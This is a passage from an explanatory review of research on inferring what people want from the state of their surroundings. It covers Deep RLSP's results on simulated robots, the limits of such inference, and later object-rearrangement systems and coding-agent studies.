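The horizon T starts at 1 and grows to 10. The program adds a step when the updates become small, or after at most ten updates. Short pasts are easier to match, and they limit the errors of the inverse networks, which use each estimate to make the next. If an error grew by 30% at every step, it would be 14 times as large after ten steps and about 2,600 times as large after thirty. Lindner and Shah got worse results with horizons of up to 30, and found that the simulated pasts looked reasonable for about ten steps and then deteriorated.

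Ten steps of the half-cheetah simulation last half a second. That may be enough to work out how a leg got into the air, but explaining a tidy kitchen would mean accounting for weeks of behaviour.

### Results on simulated robots

Lindner and Shah first repeated the gridworld tests, and Deep RLSP behaved as the exact algorithm had. They knew that the stated reward alone led to bad behaviour, so they could increase the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which made the test fairly easy.

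The main tests simulated a pole balanced on a cart, the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP received only these states. They then trained a new policy at length on the inferred reward and scored that policy on the true reward.

They compared this with a much simpler method that doesn't simulate the past. It averages the features of the observed states and uses the averages as the reward weights, so the robot gets more reward for being in similar states. The table gives average scores over three runs for 1, 10 and 50 observed states, in that order.

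| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Averaging the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 |
| Hopper, test ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 |

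With one state, the pole scores average 303, with a standard error of 299. Three scores can only vary that much if one run nearly succeeded and the other two failed almost at once, so the average does not reflect partial success in each run. The results with 10 and 50 states have the same pattern. The researchers also had to add recordings of an expert balancing the pole, because in random recordings it falls too quickly for the inverse dynamics model to learn what a balanced pole looks like.

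Averaging scored higher in nine of the fifteen comparisons. On the backward-running cheetah, it reached 93% of the expert's score from one state, compared with 43% for Deep RLSP. The forward-running results are too variable to favour either method. The two hopper rows show scores for the same policies, which hopped but tended to fall forwards, so the score depends heavily on the penalty for falling. More states did not reliably help either method.

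Lindner and Shah also tested GAIL, an established imitation method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. They gave GAIL the same states as Deep RLSP, plus the expert's action in each state and the state that followed. GAIL balanced the pole perfectly, but scored below zero on the cheetah in five of six cases. Methods designed for full demonstrations may do badly with so little data, so this comparison is weaker evidence for Deep RLSP than beating averaging would have been.

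The states in these tests also include the speed of every joint, which a photograph would not, so one state of a running cheetah shows which way it is going and how fast. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that this makes the task easier than it sounds. The states also came from policies trained on a single reward in the robot's own body. A person in a kitchen has hands, pursues several things at once and leaves most objects standing still. A household robot would also have to turn what it learned about the person into actions for a different body, which these tests did not require.

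### Balancing and jumping

Running has an obvious reward, so there is little need to infer it. For a more interesting test, Lindner and Shah used a program that discovers distinct ways of moving without being given a reward. They took the two cheetah skills it found that were not some form of running. In one, the cheetah moves slowly forward on its front leg, and in the other it makes big leaps.

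Deep RLSP learned the balancing skill fairly well from one state. The cheetah stayed on one leg and hopped slowly forwards, although it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. The researchers suspect the short horizon made the cheetah unstable over longer periods. Jumping was harder to learn. With one state, the cheetah hopped erratically, with ten it made slightly bigger jumps, and with fifty it matched the original skill fairly closely.

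The paper attributes the difference to the other behaviours that could have led to each state. A cheetah upright on its front leg with slow-moving joints is probably trying to balance, since a flip would involve faster movement. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be partway through many kinds of jump. Averaging failed at both skills, and its policies looked nothing like the originals.

This is the best evidence in the paper that simulating the past helps, but it relies on people judging the similarity from videos. Lindner and Shah tried to measure how similar the learned movements were to the originals by training a network to tell them apart. They abandoned the measure because it hardly separated good imitations from visibly bad ones.

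The inferred rewards for these skills were also less accurate than they appear in the videos, which show the policies that Deep RLSP trained along the way, with limited computation. When the researchers optimised the rewards for longer, the jumping became very erratic, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The balancing reward could guide a weakly trained policy but did not describe balancing well. This matters if a robot is to use the reward in new situations, because a more capable robot would follow the flawed reward more closely.

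### When does the past have to be simulated?

Averaging treats the observed state as a description of what the person wants. This works for running because the expert wants to move fast and is moving fast in every state. It should also work for a tidy room whose owner wants it to stay as it is. In such cases, simulating the past gains little and adds the errors of two inverse networks. This probably explains much of the difference on the backward-running cheetah.

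The gridworlds show where averaging goes wrong. In the world where Alice has used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running, averaging favours keeping the remaining battery, because there is one in the observed state. Deep RLSP takes into account that there used to be two. In the apple world, the averaging robot put apples in the basket but avoided the farthest tree, because it also earned a reward for staying where Alice had been standing. The averaging robot also broke the vase, because the feature was the number of broken vases, which was zero in the observed state and so got zero weight. Lindner and Shah note that counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed this.

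Suppose a shelf holds five cups and a dust sensor reads 8. Averaging gives dust a larger weight than cups, so the robot has more reason to preserve the dust. In Deep RLSP, the dust settles in both the backward and forward simulations whatever the person does, so it cancels out. The robot therefore has to simulate the past when a state contains things that the person used up, didn't control or was only passing through. Most rooms contain all of these, so averaging would probably do worse in a home than it did on the cheetah.

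Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, prove that averaging can fail even when the observer sees a whole demonstration. Their example has two states, which we can picture as a hall and a study joined by a door that sticks. Each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, and anyone who gets into the study stays there. Someone who wants to be in the study will still be in the hall with probability 1/2 after one attempt and 1/4 after two. If each moment counts half as much as the one before, the hall receives two thirds of the total weight:

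share of the hall = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3

Here γ is how much each moment counts relative to the one before. An observer who averages the states concludes that the person likes the hall, and a robot that imitates them never tries the door. With γ = 0.9, the hall's share falls to 18% and averaging gives the right answer. Averaging fails whenever γ is below 2/3, because early moments then get a lot of weight.

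Their own method, CIRL, assumes that the person wanted to reach some goal state g, and estimates:

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(reward of the path for g) / Z_g

Z_g is large when many paths would do well at reaching g. Dividing by it makes reaching a difficult goal stronger evidence than reaching an easy one, much as greater effort is stronger evidence in the naive utility calculus. Z_g is hard to compute, so the agent practises reaching goals it has set itself and trains a network to recover the goal from each attempt.

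### What has improved since 2021

CIRL infers a goal from a demonstration. Wantlin and colleagues also tested the agent with only the demonstration's last state as the goal. This was a strong baseline on tasks where the robot could reach its goal and stay there. They point out that it would fail for jumping, because the robot may be back on the ground in the last state. A similar problem had come up in 2021 with the jumping cheetah.

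Robots have become much better at learning from a single state. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of a block in the correct bin, with no rewards or demonstrations. The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up and place it. But the arm was given that state as its goal, whereas a robot in somebody's kitchen would first have to work out which parts of the scene anybody wanted.

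Meta Motivo, a model for controlling a simulated human body, can also take one pose as its instruction. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained it partly on recordings of human movement (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). The model represents each state by a list of numbers that depends on which behaviours lead there, whereas the 2021 autoencoder learned only to rebuild the state. To imitate a movement, it averages these lists over the states in that movement. This is the averaging baseline with better features, and it performed competitively with methods built for particular tasks. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the same approach for humanoid robots and can refine a pose by trial and error in a simulator. Better features don't remove the problem with the study door, and Wantlin and colleagues aimed their proof at this family of methods.

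The inverse networks were the weakest part of Deep RLSP, and Lindner and Shah hoped that progress in *world models*, networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, would improve them. Most of that progress has been in predicting forwards. According to *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023), models that simulate backwards in time were still a small part of the field, and researchers had mostly used them to help agents learn from less data or return to rewarding states.

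Two later projects show that backward prediction has become more practical. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a "reverse world model" on an agent's recordings played backwards. When their agent fails to make coffee in a game-like kitchen, the model generates a picture of how the kitchen would have needed to look for the agent to act correctly. In a trial with 70 people, those who saw these pictures understood the failures better. The model can therefore produce useful earlier states from images, but the researchers used it to explain an agent to people rather than to help an agent understand people.

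In *Σ-LeWM*, Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict earlier states as well as later ones, and to predict the action between two states. It succeeded 81% of the time on one simulated manipulation benchmark, compared with 58% for the model it was based on. The extra training improved the model's learned features, and Deep RLSP also depends on learned features. But the finished system plans only forwards, so these results don't show whether backward predictions would stay accurate over hundreds of steps.

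Of these later systems, only the model of Chandra and colleagues samples pasts from a single state to infer what somebody wanted, and it chooses among a list of possible goals. None of the systems starts from a home that people have lived in. An easier test would be to repeat the 2021 experiments without the joint speeds. A still picture of a running cheetah doesn't directly show which way it is going, so averaging should lose much of its advantage, and the missing information would have to come from simulating the past.

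## What can the state of the world not tell an agent?

In one of the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, Alice started in the bottom left corner and her goal was a black door. No sensible route to the door went near the room's vase, so the vase would have survived whether she valued it or had never noticed it. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the purple door.

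The robot correctly inferred a weight near zero from what it knew, but it should not have acted as though Alice had shown that she didn't mind.

### Where did she start, and how long ago?

The robot avoided breaking the vase once Shah and colleagues no longer told it where Alice had started and had it treat every starting state as equally likely. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest way to the black door would have run through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she had avoided it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one starting point in four leads through the vase, and that from there a careless Alice breaks it 90% of the time and a careful one 5%. The vase then survives with probability 0.78 if she is careless and 0.99 if she is careful. This favours a careful Alice by only about 1.3 to 1, but a robot that can easily walk around the vase needs little evidence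 to do so.

Oddly, the robot behaved better when it did not know the starting point. Shah and colleagues explain that when it does know, only a few pasts fit the final state, and RLSP infers too much from them. This is convincing for the carpets in their first world, because RLSP had inferred a slight liking for them that disappeared when the starting point was uncertain. It is less convincing for the distant vase, because Alice really had started in the corner, and the robot got the right answer by considering walks she never took. It would have protected a pile of old newspapers in the same place too. Uncertainty about the starting point is still sensible, because a needless detour does little harm, but here it made the robot more cautious without teaching it anything about Alice.

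The planning horizon, the number of steps the robot assumes Alice has taken, matters more. Shah and colleagues varied it and found that the robot performed worse when it was too small. Someone who has taken only one or two steps could be heading for almost anything, so many different rewards explain the state about equally well. The robot then does roughly what it would have done with the stated reward alone.

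When the robot assumed too long a horizon, it still learned what not to do. A vase that has survived a hundred steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived twenty, so the error makes the robot too confident that Alice wants the vase whole. Tasks were harder to infer. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice is keen to pick apples if she has had just enough time to pick two, but if she has had a hundred steps, she could have picked many more and apparently didn't care much. In the battery world, the state of the train after a hundred steps implied that Alice had waited until the 98th to put the battery in. That is hard to explain, because she should have put it in much sooner if she wanted the train to run, and had no reason to put it in at all if she didn't.

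A designer who can't tell how long people have lived somewhere should therefore guess high if the aim is to prevent damage, and put little trust in the chores the robot infers. Shah and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to gridworlds, since people make long plans and a robot may see the result of only part of one. Lindner and Shah made the horizon matter less in Deep RLSP, but the program then no longer uses how long people have lived somewhere as evidence.

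### Preference, constraint or mistake?

Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who doesn't care about tidiness has a messy room 90% of the time. Someone who does care has a messy room 20% of the time in an ordinary week, but 90% of the time when working late every night. After seeing the mess, an observer who started at even odds and assumes an ordinary week should be only 18% confident that Bob wants a tidy room. An observer who knows about the late nights should stay at 50%.

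The mess then isn't evidence either way, but other parts of the room may be. If Bob watered his plants that week, he gave up scarce time for them, so by the naive utility calculus they probably matter to him. RLSP could conclude this only if the modelled world included his job. In the gridworlds, Alice has nothing to do outside the room, so a chore she leaves undone looks like one she doesn't want done.

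Bob may also have made a mistake. The softmax-rational person from the beginning returns the milk to the fridge 95% of the time if that is better by 3 units, while an indifferent person would return it half the time. A visitor who finds the milk on the counter therefore has evidence of about 10 to 1 for indifference, even if this was a rare lapse. Someone who had watched for twenty evenings and seen the milk go back on nineteen of them would have evidence of about 20,000 to 1 against indifference. The visitor can't see the earlier choices because the milk's location shows only the most recent one.

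Breakages are different because they last. If a careful person knocks a vase over once in a thousand crossings on average, the probability that it is broken after a thousand crossings is 0.63. An indifferent person would almost certainly have broken it by then, so a broken vase favours indifference by only 1.6 to 1, while an intact one would be overwhelming evidence of care. An agent in an old house can therefore learn much more from unbroken objects than from broken ones.

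### Whose wishes, and from when?

RLSP assumes a single resident. Suppose one person likes the living room at 19 degrees, another likes it at 23, and they have agreed on 21. A model that assumes one resident will infer that this person likes 21. This does no harm while both are at home, but if one of them goes away for a week, a robot that keeps the room at 21 will not give the other the temperature they prefer. Lindner and Shah point out that in any realistic setting the state results from many people's choices, and that these people constrain one another. They expect this to require new algorithms. The people in a shared home may also differ in how much they influence it. A spotless kitchen in a flat of three may be the work of one person, while the other two would accept a less clean kitchen if it meant fewer arguments about washing up.

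People also value conditions that nobody brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do. RLSP would not infer that anybody wants it. It might even wrongly infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they have been adding it for generations. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. Penalties for side effects could protect such conditions whatever their cause. General knowledge would also help, since an agent could know that people need oxygen without inferring it from the state of the world.

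The state of the world can mislead an agent about what a person wants if it is unfinished, imposed on the person, or out of date. RLSP treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plan, so if the robot arrives the day before she moves house, the packed boxes in her living room look like something she was trying to achieve. A tenant whose lease forbids nails has bare walls whether or not she likes pictures. A house where the youngest child is nine may still have a stair gate that nobody needs. Looking again a week later would correct the robot's mistake about the boxes, but the walls and the gate would look the same, so the robot would have to learn about the lease and the children's ages in some other way.

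### Can behaviour separate wishes from mistakes?

A better model of Bob's week or Alice's lease would resolve most of these cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can't supply one part of such a model, namely the way people's wishes turn into actions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses:

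behaviour = p(R)

Suppose an observer knows exactly what someone would do in every possible situation. Very different pairs still produce the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, with ordinary human weaknesses | What we would normally say the person wants |
| The same planner, but pursuing the opposite of its reward | The opposite of what we would say they want |
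| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

On the second line's account, whoever built the house of cards wanted the cards flat on the table and was astonishingly bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Two minus signs turn the normal account into its opposite, so the two are almost equally simple. The pairs in the last two lines need a program little longer than one for the behaviour itself, and no pair that produces the behaviour can have a much shorter one. The normal account, they argue, needs a longer program because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They cite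 an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of these people's wishes would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that the normal account is longer is a conjecture, and the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest way to describe it might be as a set of desires plus some weaknesses, just as the law of gravity is shorter than a list of where every planet has been. But even if this is right, we can't use simplicity to rule out the reversed account, because it is about as short as the normal one.

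Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a less artificial case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants his money, she has concluded that he probably doesn't have the pair. If she is in love with him and wants him to win, she has judged from his manner that he does have it. Her wishes in the two stories are opposite, and so are her beliefs about who will win. We could probably tell which story is true by watching her play when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but reply that we would already be relying on many assumptions about how people work.

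They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a designer can build them into a program. RLSP already assumes that Alice is softmax-rational, which means she usually does what is better for her. This rules out the reversed planner, but it also makes RLSP misjudge what people want when their mistakes follow a pattern. If Alice's phone rings at breakfast every day and she forgets the milk every time, RLSP will infer that she wants it on the counter.

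In practice, seeing only a state makes this problem worse. Somebody watching Alice would hear the phone, and might see her come back later, sniff the milk and pour it away. A watcher who shares our ordinary assumptions would recognise these as signs that she made a mistake. A robot that sees only the carton has much less chance of discovering that its model of her is wrong. In the strict sense, the problem can't get worse, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows all of a person's behaviour and still can't exclude any reward function.

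### Adding other evidence

Jeon and colleagues' *reward-rational choice* can be used to combine the state with other things Alice has said or done. It treats each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks the better of two attempts | The two attempts | The one she picked |
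| She switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stays where it is |
| She gives an instruction | Everything she could have said | Any behaviour that fits her words |
| She leaves the room in a certain state | Every possible state | Any past that ends in that state |

For the state s and a reward function r, this gives:

P(s | r) = exp(β × average reward of the pasts that end in s) / the sum of the same expression over every possible state

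The other kinds of evidence have formulas of the same form. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Suppose the papers on Alice's floor lie in neat stacks, which favours their being important by 2 to 1. She then switches the robot off as it reaches for them, which favours this by 5 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour it by 10 to 1. Multiplying overstates the strength of the evidence when the pieces are closely connected. For example, a note on the papers and the same request made aloud are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

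The multiplication doesn't depend on Jeon and colleagues' formula for the state, so a robot could use RLSP's more realistic sum over pasts instead.

The same calculation can help the robot decide what to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' method, the robot chooses the type of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and it can also account for the person's time. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. A robot that has already looked around the house would probably learn little by asking about the vase in the busy hallway, so it would do better to ask about the one in the corner where nobody goes.

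An instruction is also only evidence of what someone wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so a robot should interpret the reward in light of those situations. If a designer pictures an empty room and writes a reward for reaching the purple door, the reward is good evidence that they want the robot at the door but no evidence of how they want it to treat vases. The state of a home can provide that missing evidence for the objects in it.

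### Separating an errand from lasting wishes

Shah and colleagues would add only Alice's lasting conditions to the instruction, and leave out the errand she happened to be on. With θ_frame for the weights of those conditions, the robot's reward becomes:

θ_final = θ_frame + λ × θ_stated

They did not build this, but *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) has since attempted a similar separation using demonstrations of several tasks. It starts from the observation that a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method is given the reward for each task and looks for actions that would have earned the person more reward but that they didn't take. Somebody who carries plates one at a time when a tall stack would be quicker is probably worried about dropping them.

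A program that learns constraints from demonstrations of only one task tends to forbid too much. A person making toast never opens the oven, so the program may learn that opening the oven is wrong. Demonstrations of baking correct this, but identifying a constraint exactly can take a great many demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that exact identification is possible with as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 500 in a room with 100 states and five actions. They consider exact identification the wrong goal for realistic problems, and aim for a robot that is about as safe as the people it learned from.

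In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm had to learn a rule about how fast to move across different tasks. When the rule was learned from a single task, the original arm moved at the right speed, but a new arm trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even on the same task. In another test, rewards learned on one type of task, such as closing a drawer, brought new arms to between 82% and 93% of the target speed on that type of task, but only 20% to 50% on others. Training on a wide variety of tasks solved the problem. The negative reward that RLSP mistakenly assigns to batteries could cause trouble in a new house in the same way.

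A robot often won't know what each person was trying to do. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who are going to different places but all keep their distance from other cars. Its method allows any behaviour whose average features lie between those of the safe drivers. If one driver brakes hard twice an hour and changes lane six times, and another brakes hard four times and changes lane twice, the robot may brake hard three times an hour and change lane four times. This guarantees safety if the drivers were safe, but it can rule out good driving that nobody has demonstrated.

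Lindner and colleagues also prove that applying the same fixed penalty to everyone can't always represent a shared limit. Suppose a household allows each person to use the tumble dryer twice a week. One person gains 4 units from each use and another gains 6, and both use it twice. If a penalty of 5 per use replaced the limit, the first would never use the dryer and the second would use it every day. θ_frame has the same difficulty with such limits because its weights are fixed, although a large enough penalty would work for a rule such as "never break a vase".

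All three methods learn from demonstrations. To learn from states instead, a robot could compare many homes, but it would find only the wishes that people share. The papers on the floor are specific to Alice, and in a comparison between homes they would look like part of an errand. The robot would do better to observe her home over several weeks. If the dishes come and go while the papers stay in the same order, she probably wants the papers left alone.

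### When should the robot ask?

If Alice asks the robot to clean a room that has been messy for months, the robot has less reason to hesitate over the mess than over the neat stacks of paper in the middle of it, since her instruction didn't mention the stacks and throwing them away can't be undone. Coding agents face similar choices when someone asks them to tidy a project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that throwing the papers away gains 1 unit if they are rubbish and loses 50 if they are chapters of a book. Interrupting Alice to ask loses 0.2, and she will know the answer. The robot should then ask whenever its confidence that the papers are rubbish is between 20% and 99.6%. Below that range, it should leave the papers alone without asking. Above it, the robot should throw them away, because the chance of destroying the chapters is too small to justify interrupting her.

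Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a rule for recognising the moment to stop. For each action a, the robot calculates how much it would lose under each reward function that Alice may have:

impact of a = the average, over the possible rewards r, of max(Q_r(do nothing) − Q_r(a), 0)

Q_r is the total reward the robot can expect after the action if r is correct. The robot subtracts this impact when it chooses its next action, but not when it evaluates longer plans, so it can start a plan and stop partway.

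They tested the rule in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become dough, and dough can become either a cake or avocado toast. If Alice wants one of these but the robot doesn't know which, it should make the dough and wait. Suppose the two are equally likely and the one she wants is worth 10. Making dough loses nothing, but baking the cake loses 10 if she wanted toast, so its impact is 5. If she might want pasta, which needs the flour itself, even making the dough has an impact. With Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own way of combining rewards, the robot usually behaved as intended, although it occasionally did nothing instead of making dough.

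In one test, RLSP inferred one of the two rewards from a kitchen that already contained a cake. It gave cakes a small positive weight, and the other reward, which was stated, also favoured cakes. The robot baked another cake with six of the seven ways of combining the rewards. The robot did not ask Alice anything in any of the tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that future robots will also need to keep their questions relevant, for example by not asking Alice what colour she would like the walls while they are baking a cake.

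To ask, the robot also needs to know which features it is uncertain about, and RLSP can't show this because it returns a single set of weights. Shah and colleagues suggest using the slower, sampling-based version of their algorithm to find the features that remain uncertain and those where a confident inference contradicts the instruction. The robot could then ask about the vase before walking through it.

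## Do household robots and language-model agents draw such inferences?

A robot putting away the shopping has to decide where a jar of peanut butter goes in a pantry that somebody else arranged. It could work out, as RLSP does, what the owner must want for the pantry to look as it does. Most recent systems take the simpler approach of finding a pattern in where things already are and continuing it. Software agents have a similar choice when they add to a program that other people wrote. Copying a pattern often gives the same result as understanding the reasons behind it, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that a system has inferred what anybody wants.

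### Finding a place for a new object

Early tidying robots mostly followed one idea of tidiness for everybody, and some developers still work this way. *TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores desk layouts on six properties, such as alignment and the gaps between objects. The scores correlate at 0.55 with people's rankings, so they capture some of what people generally find tidy. But a robot can't learn from them that Alice keeps her peanut butter next to the bread.

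For that, the robot needs evidence about Alice. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) use both a person's earlier arrangements of the same place and what is on the shelves now. They hired 72 online workers, who each arranged six sets of household objects in one simulated place, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For each test, the researchers removed some of the objects from one of a worker's six arrangements. A model then had to return them to where the worker had put them, using what was left on the shelves and the worker's other five arrangements.

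Their own model, ContextSortLM, has GPT-4 do this in three steps. GPT-4 first writes rules describing each earlier arrangement. It then merges the rules into one list, which can give several places for the same kind of object, because somebody who keeps all the mugs together may not mind which shelf they are on. Finally, the program rewrites the current contents of the shelves as a series of Python commands that each pick up an object and put it somewhere, and GPT-4 continues the series for the remaining objects.

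| Model | Evidence about the person | Objects put where the person had put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current shelves | 31% to 37% |

ConSOR's low score understates how much a model can infer from the current shelves. The other three models draw on GPT-4's considerable knowledge of where people keep things, which ConSOR lacks. When the shelves were nearly full, ConSOR made about as many mistakes as TidyBot, so nearly full shelves were about as useful as an earlier arrangement.

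Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 people which models' arrangements perfectly matched what the worker seemed to want. Where there were several types of surface, 61% said ContextSortLM's arrangements did. Where all the surfaces were alike, only about 40% said so, slightly fewer than for APRICOT. The raters accepted most variations, so a robot can put an object somewhere its owner never had and still satisfy the owner. But the raters objected when a model filled an easily reached shelf with things nobody would need there.

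ContextSortLM also treats accidents as preferences. If somebody once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the model may infer that mugs belong there. A person would probably assume this was a mistake, because few people have a reason to chill a mug. Ramachandruni and Chernova hope to make the model ignore such outliers, but it would then also ignore an unusual item that somebody keeps in the fridge on purpose.

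Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *OMAR*, describe a robot arm that has only the current shelf to go on. The arm photographs the shelf from several angles. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that takes both images and text, describes each object's contents, packaging and orientation and notes whether it is edible. It then infers how the shelf is organised and ranks the objects that the new one could stand beside. Each free position gets a score:

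score = weight of the neighbour's rank × (1 − distance to the neighbour / 25 cm)

With three ranked neighbours, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A position 5 cm from the first choice scores 0.53, which is more than any position beside the second choice can score. The arm therefore chooses a position beside the second mainly when it can't reach a good one near the first.

On 300 simulated shelves, the new object's fit with its neighbours averaged 60% to 63%, compared with 50% to 53% for a system that only looked for free space. However, a program had filled these shelves at random, with some tendency to put similar products together. The score compares the new object with up to three neighbours, so it measures similarity to them, not agreement with anybody's wishes. In another test, the system scored 4 to 10 points higher than a method that weighted all four properties equally. The shelves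 in that test were sorted by one property, such as packaging, and the others varied at random. This is some evidence that the system can tell how a shelf is sorted, but not that it can tell why somebody would sort it that way.

### Leaving an object out

Both of these systems assume that every object belongs on the shelves. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, APOLLO, can decide that an object doesn't belong in the room and leave it unplaced, which the paper calls abstaining.

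APOLLO deals with uncertainty separately, and never by asking the owner. A small model, trained only on one person's earlier arrangements of one place, gives each possible location a probability. In tests on the 72 workers' data, APOLLO queried a large language model whenever the probabilities of the two most likely locations differed by less than 0.15. For example, it would query the language model if the top shelf had a probability of 0.45 and the drawer 0.40, but would choose without the language model if the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.20.

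On these data, APOLLO put 61% of the objects in the right place and needed the language model for only 23% of them. The small model alone reached 59%, the same as ContextSortLM, which is built on GPT-4. This makes it harder to take such scores as a sign of understanding, because the small model starts with no knowledge of what bread or peanut butter is. It learns only which objects this person put together and where.

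To test whether the systems would leave objects unplaced when they should, Collin and Ayub had a language model play 30 householders with ten styles of organising, from displaying as much as possible to keeping very little out. ContextSortLM made the right decision for 25% of the objects, the small model for 38% and APOLLO for 39%. A robot that did nothing would have beaten ContextSortLM, because about 30% of the objects, averaged over the ten styles, should have stayed unplaced. The small model correctly left out 56% of the objects that didn't belong, but correctly placed only 17% of the rest. APOLLO correctly left out fewer (47%) and placed more (25%). Since no real person had lived in these rooms, the results are better evidence about the systems' weaknesses than about how they would do in a home.

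### The reasons people give

Knowing people's reasons for arranging objects can help a robot infer why things are where they are. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 63 people arranged objects in simulated kitchens and living rooms. Participants arranged each room twice, once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout. They then rated how satisfied they were and how well twelve statements, covering four possible reasons, described their reasoning. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of greater satisfaction rose when a rating was one standard deviation higher.

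| Reason | What it means | Odds of greater satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | The object fits well in that part of the room | × 3.0 |
| Habitual convenience | Things in frequent use are easy to reach | × 1.9 |
| Semantic coherence | Things that people use together are together | × 3.1 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | Most people would look for it there | × 1.6, possibly due to chance |

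The participants' answers fell into four groups that broadly matched these reasons and accounted for 61% of the variation. The groups overlapped. For example, a mug beside the kettle is close to where its owner uses it, easy to reach, and where a guest would look. Some participants also mentioned appearance, or a toddler in the house, which the four reasons don't cover well.

People often disagreed about where things should go. For every pair of participants, Fashae and colleagues divided the number of placements the two shared by the number of different placements they made between them. The average was 0.27, which means two people typically put about 43% of the objects in the same place. They agreed on roughly half the objects in the kitchen and a little over a third in the living room. A robot that relied only on general knowledge of where things go would therefore put many objects in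 the wrong place in any particular home.

Fashae and colleagues turned the four reasons into a reward function for a planning program:

reward = w₁ × spatial + w₂ × habitual + w₃ × semantic + w₄ × commonsense

This is a weighted sum of features, as in RLSP, but the weights came from each person's questionnaire, not from the room. The researchers tried the planner on four people with different priorities. It matched 80% and 90% of two people's placements in the kitchen, and 40% and 60% of two others' in the living room. Another participant's arrangement would have matched about 50% in the kitchen and 36% in the living room, so the planner did clearly better for three people and hardly better for the one it matched at 40%. It had also learned typical positions from the participants' first arrangements, so the weights don't explain all of its success. Running the planner with another person's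 weights would show how much the weights contribute.

An algorithm like RLSP could in principle estimate these weights from the state of a room, but this is difficult because there are often several possible reasons for putting an object in the same place. The mug beside the kettle hardly helps to distinguish them. A waffle iron on the most accessible shelf of a crowded kitchen is more informative, because it suggests that somebody makes a lot of waffles.

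### What coding agents take from existing code

A software project's files also show what earlier programmers chose, but seldom why. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents do with this evidence, running 5,625 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

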